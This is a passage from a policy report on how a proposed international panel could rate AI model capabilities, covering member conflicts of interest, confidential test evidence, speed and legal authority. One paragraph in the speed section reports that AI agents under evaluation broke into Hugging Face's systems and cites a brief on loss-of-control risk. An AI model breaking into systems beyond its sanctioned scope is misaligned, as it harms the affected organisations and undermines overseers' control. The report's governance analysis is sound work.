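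Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, traces part of the problem to the founding resolution. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the panel's leaders to write the rules while also producing an annual report.

The panel's funding has also raised concerns. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund support it, but the panel has not said how much each gave or on what conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Government nominations can also cause conflict. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International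 Scientific Panel*.

An earlier proposal would have limited industry ties more strictly but given governments more influence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a core committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or governments. Each of four working groups would have had 15 to 20 experts, including at most three with industry ties. A council of 40 governments could have changed the annual report by a two-thirds vote.

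Morse and colleagues took their models from civil aviation and nuclear energy, not from IARC or ICRP. But one of those models, the International Atomic Energy Agency, bases its radiation standards largely on ICRP's recommendations.

### Members

A developer's staff know how they trained a model and how to get its best performance, but they also stand to lose money if a panel delays its release. IARC's Invited Specialist role fits them well because they could draft the description of the model and its tests, answer questions, and leave the rating to others. A rival company's staff should have the same role, since they could gain from a competitor's delay or lose if the panel later applied the same standard to them.

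Shares can create a bigger conflict of interest than jobs. Someone who left an AI developer five years ago may still hold stock worth far more than a year's salary, and its value could depend on the next release. WHO's form covers holdings above $5,000 and exempts broad funds. An AI panel should keep that exemption, because anyone with an ordinary pension fund probably owns a little Microsoft and Google stock.

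Evaluators paid by developers have the best practical knowledge of the tests, but they want to be hired again. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Government testers such as AISI's staff don't rely on developers' fees, but if their test is the main evidence, they would be judging their own work. They could present the results and then leave while the other panel members rate those results. IARC lets authors stay and vote, which is easier to defend when dozens of groups have studied an agent.

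Grants are harder to deal with. A researcher funded by an AI safety charity may feel pressure to find danger, and one funded by an industry group may feel pressure to find none. A donor that funds safety research and has also invested in a developer could create both kinds of pressure. But excluding everyone with such a grant would rule out much of the field. Publishing the grant should usually be enough, unless the funder has a stake in the company under review.

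To test for fixed opinions, WHO considers whether an expert leads an organisation with a settled public position. This test will be awkward to apply to AI, where many leading scientists also run organisations. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. A panel should decide such cases in advance and publish its reasons. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must step aside.

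| Person | Possible role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of any AI developer | Invited Specialist | May draft factual descriptions but not ratings |
| Former employee | Member | Left at least two years ago and holds no shares |
| Evaluator whom a developer pays | Member | Steps aside for that developer's models |
| Government tester | Member | Leaves while others rate the tester's own work |
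| Researcher with a safety or industry grant | Member | Publishes the grant, and the funder has no stake in the developer |
| Head of a campaign or trade group | Observer | The panel pays travel costs for groups that cannot afford them |

The two-year period in the table is a compromise. WHO's four-year period, counted back from December 2026, starts almost exactly at the release of ChatGPT, so it would exclude nearly everyone who has worked on modern chatbots inside a company. Morse and colleagues would have excluded only people with current ties, which would let an engineer rate a former colleague's model a few days after resigning.

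There are probably enough experts without conflicts of interest to fill one panel. IARC's phthalates meeting had 23 members. An AI panel of that size would need perhaps seven or eight people with deep experience of AI models, because only the evidence on component skills requires it. Specialists in clinical trials could rate uplift studies, and people who defend hospital or bank networks could judge whether a cyber range is realistic.

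Recruiting from around the world would be harder. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Paying members well would also help, since a ban like IARC's on related paid work would cost an AI expert a lot of consulting income.

### Evidence

IARC's rule that panels use only public evidence lets outsiders check the panels' work. A strict version of this rule for AI would exclude most tests that developers run. A company may publish a score in a system card without the instructions, the number of attempts or the records of what the model did, and outsiders can't judge a test from the score alone.

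Some of this secrecy protects the public. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a popular browser and writes a working exploit for it, the exploit is excellent evidence of capability, but publishing it before the browser's maker fixes the flaw would help criminals. Unlike a rat study, a capability test can also lose its value once it is published, because a developer may train its next model on the questions, deliberately or not.

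But with confidential access, an AI panel would rely on company studies that critics could not read in full, as regulators did with glyphosate. Even when the evidence is public, a panel may depend on companies for it. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel calls developers' assessments of their own models a weakness and then relies heavily on evidence from developers.

There are several ways to compromise:

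| Method | What outsiders can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure review | A summary of each test, with the results and a reason for each omission | They have to trust the panel's reading |
| Independent repeat | Results from a team with no stake in the model | It takes time and needs the developer's cooperation |
| Delayed release | The full records, once publication is safe | The model may be obsolete by then |
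| Advance register | A list of planned tests, published before anyone runs them | A company can try the tests privately first |

Secure review is the most practical starting point, because the panel can begin work as soon as the developer hands over its records. Each summary should give the model version, the tools, the budget, and the number of attempts and successes. AISI published roughly this information about Zero Energy, and it was enough to rate that test without seeing the attack itself.

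A developer would need a chance to flag dangerous details before publication. To keep developers from using that chance to delay bad news, the panel could allow five working days for comments and treat silence as consent, as IARC does with WHO. The panel would make the final decision. Without such a rule, secure review would depend on developers promising not to interfere, and none of the 12 companies had made that promise.

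The panel could also require less checking for confidential evidence that a model is dangerous than for confidential evidence that it is safe. A company has little reason to invent evidence of danger, so the panel could accept it after a secure review. Confidential evidence could lower a rating only if an independent team had repeated the test. This would be unfair to an honest company with a safe model, which would have to wait for the repeat. It would also encourage companies to submit only reassuring results. The rule would therefore work best if companies registered their tests in advance, so that the panel could ask about any missing results.

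### Speed

IARC took 13 months to go from its list of agents to the summary on phthalates, and will have taken nearly two years by the time it publishes the full volume. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a developer would release four or five models before an IARC panel published its first summary.

Other scientific panels are slower still. Oweke puts a cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) at six to seven years and a cycle of its counterpart on biodiversity at three. Those bodies spend much of that time reviewing drafts, which is hard to do quickly.

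The UN panel has shown that experts can work faster. It wrote its first report in about three months, through a three-day meeting and more than 60 online ones. In September it also published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) calls the brief an "advance unedited version" and finds that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems.

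The panel gave up some rigor and transparency to work quickly. Oweke notes that its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Tucker and colleagues criticize the first report for smoothing over disagreement and not explaining how the panel chose its priorities. Forty people with three months to cover everything from farming to human rights will struggle to record every dispute. A panel that rates one capability of one model has much less to cover.

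IARC's timetable could also be shortened. The phthalates summary appeared 24 days after the meeting opened, and most of the preceding year was taken up by finding experts, checking them for conflicts of interest, collecting studies and writing drafts. A panel that had done this work in advance could almost fit its meeting and summary into the 30 days of access the American order proposes. It would have to draft its review from earlier models in the same series, then add the new results.

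A standing panel would make this possible, but its members could become too close to the developers they see every month, or too attached to their own earlier ratings. ICRP's critics make a similar complaint. A pool of about 60 people who have already passed the conflict-of-interest checks might work better. The panel's staff could draw 20 for each evaluation and replace a third of the pool every year.

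The panel could also publish a provisional rating within 30 days, with the main gaps in the evidence, and a final one after three months. Without a provisional rating, officials would still have to decide, probably relying on the developer's claims. But people might act on the provisional rating and miss a later correction, so it should support only precautions that are easy to reverse, such as limiting access for a few weeks.

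Every rating should also have a review date. IARC has no automatic review and has left its classification of glyphosate in place despite newer evidence. Some AI companies already use fixed triggers for their own tests. Stelling and colleagues report that Naver, a South Korean company, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

Frequent reviews could overwhelm the panel. If eight developers each released four models a year and the panel rated three capabilities in each, it would have to make 96 ratings a year. It could reduce the load by giving each new model at least its predecessor's rating until tests showed otherwise, and by holding a full review only when quick tests found a large improvement.

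This would also correct a bad incentive in the evidence scheme, under which a developer can keep a model "not classifiable" by avoiding outside tests. If the earlier Kimi K3 had been rated "probable", Kimi K3.1 Pro would have started with that rating too, and Moonshot would have had to submit it for testing to show that removing cyberattack material had made a real difference.

### Authority

IARC and ICRP only advise. This gives companies less reason to lobby them or challenge them in court, and it lets members report an inconvenient result without deciding what happens to a product. But governments and companies can ignore the advice.

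IARC's history suggests that a panel's advice may come to have legal and financial effects. California built IARC's categories into Proposition 65, lawyers used them in court, and investors sold cannabis shares after a classification. If an AI panel rated a leading model "established" for cyberattacks, insurers and corporate customers would probably react within days. The panel should therefore have strict conflict-of-interest rules from the start, even if it has no legal power.

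A legal trigger would make a rating automatically require some action. Legislators could not debate each new model in the few months before the next one, so a trigger may be the only way for the law to keep up. But it would also give developers much more at stake in each rating. Companies would fight over who sits on the panel, and members might quietly demand more proof before choosing a category that could cost a developer billions.

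Attaching only modest duties to a rating would reduce these problems. A "probable" rating could require a developer to give independent testers access, protect the model's weights to a set standard and publish its reasons for releasing the model. These duties don't ban a product, so a wrong rating would do limited harm. The EU could add them to its code of practice. In California, a company could write the panel's ratings into its own framework, and SB-53's fines might then apply if it ignored them, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

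The panel could also follow ICRP and recommend a limit for governments to adopt. Morse and colleagues suggested something similar, a working group that would offer possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk. Governments would then be openly responsible for how much danger the public has to accept. But ICRP's limits took years to reach national law, and there is no agreed unit for expressing a limit on AI. A limit also attracts political opposition. The American order on nuclear energy criticized the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, though much of the pressure fell on the regulator that used it.

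It makes sense for governments to vote on a limit, which depends on how much risk society will accept, but not on a rating, which is a factual judgment about, for example, whether a model can break into a network. Tucker and colleagues think the most serious threat to the IPCC's independence is that governments approve its summaries line by line. Morse and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments are more likely to use a report they have approved. An AI panel could address both concerns by publishing its ratings without government approval and sending any proposed limit to governments for a vote.

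A panel needs money that a displeased government or company cannot easily withdraw. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled contributions, so that no single country's money pays for a particular result. Developers could contribute through a compulsory fee based on revenue, as long as they had no say in how the panel spent it. Pooled funding can still fall short. IARC has many members but lacks funds, partly because some pay late.

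### Procedures to adopt, adapt or leave

| Procedure | Source | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate hazard separately from risk | IARC | Adopt | A model's ability can stay the same while its safeguards and users change |
| Publish names and interests before a meeting | IARC | Adopt | Outsiders can report what an expert left out, as a journalist did with Ahlbom |
| Invited Specialists | IARC | Adopt | Developers' staff know things that nobody else does |
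| Publish the assumptions used when data run out | ICRP | Adopt | Researchers can test them, as INWORKS tested ICRP's factor of two |
| Reduce risk further below the limit when this is cheap | ICRP | Adopt | A model just under a threshold can still do harm |
| Fixed rules for combining ratings | IARC | Adapt | AI needs different evidence streams and a definition of the exact system |
| Four-year period for past employment | WHO | Adapt | It would exclude nearly everyone with recent experience inside a developer |
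| Public evidence only | IARC | Adapt | Some of the best evidence is dangerous to publish |
| A new panel for each evaluation | IARC | Adapt | A pool of vetted experts is faster and still allows fresh membership |
| Public consultation on drafts | ICRP | Adapt | It suits limits, but would delay ratings and invite lobbying |
| Permanently secret drafts | IARC | Leave | Releasing them after the final rating would let the panel answer charges of tampering |
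| Re-evaluation without a fixed date | IARC | Leave | A rating could outlast the model it describes |
| One commission that both judges the science and sets the limit | ICRP | Leave | Governments should answer for how much risk the public bears |
| A numerical limit on yearly harm | ICRP | Leave for now | Estimates of damage can be wrong by a factor of thousands |
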